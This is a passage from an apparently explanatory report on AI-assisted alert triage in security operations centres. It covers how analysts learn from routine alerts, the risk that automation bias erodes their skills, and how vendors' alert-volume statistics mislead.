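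Routine triage can be good training at first and a burden later, because an analyst probably learns more from the fiftieth VPN alert than from the five-thousandth. Learning from a live queue is also hard because it contains hardly any attacks and analysts seldom find out whether they were right. A SOC could therefore let an AI handle most routine alerts while new analysts practise on old ones with known outcomes, including plenty of staged attacks, which helped people learn in Dutt and colleagues' experiment. New analysts would still need some live cases to learn how the organisation works.

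Experienced analysts might also lose skills. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, warn that people who rely heavily on automation can lose cognitive skill and overlook contradictory information. They recommend choosing what to automate based on the task and process, regularly assessing how the automation performs, and training analysts to work with it. Their warning draws on research into automation in general, and they did not measure skill loss among SOC analysts.

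A direct test of how AI affects analysts' skills would randomly assign new analysts to work with or without it for six months, then have both groups triage the same set of past alerts unaided. The AI group might do worse because it had practised less, or better because it had spent the time on more instructive cases. Asking analysts whether they feel less skilled can't replace this test. In Swimlane's survey, job satisfaction was about the same among people who thought AI was helping their skills and people who thought the opposite, so managers can't rely on low job satisfaction to reveal a training problem.

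### How many alerts a team really gets

Vendors often justify automation with the number of alerts a SOC receives. In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), Fuchs puts it at more than 3,000 a day for enterprises. Another popular figure is 4,500, which Activant Capital's *The Long Road to Automating the SOC* (2025) takes from a 2023 survey by Vectra, a threat-detection software vendor. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 45% of respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some at large enterprises received more than 100,000.

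An average across such different organisations is a poor guide to any one of them, and the count also depends on the stage of processing at which it is taken. Practitioners told Alahmadi and colleagues that an "alert" comes from a single security tool, while an "alarm" comes from the SIEM after it combines several alerts. At the supercomputing centre, automatic blocking cut about 25,000 network alerts a day to about 13,800, and Microsoft's grouping leaves its large customers with at most 232 incidents. A vendor who counts before filtering or grouping can make the same team's workload look many times larger.

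Dropzone AI's survey found that teams never investigate or validate 55% of alerts, and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one. Many alerts plausibly go unread, but the survey can't show how much harm this does. At the supercomputing centre, 76% of alerts came from legitimate activity or failed attacks. Depending on which 55% of alerts a team ignored there, it could miss none of the successful attacks or all three that the SOC later traced in those alerts.
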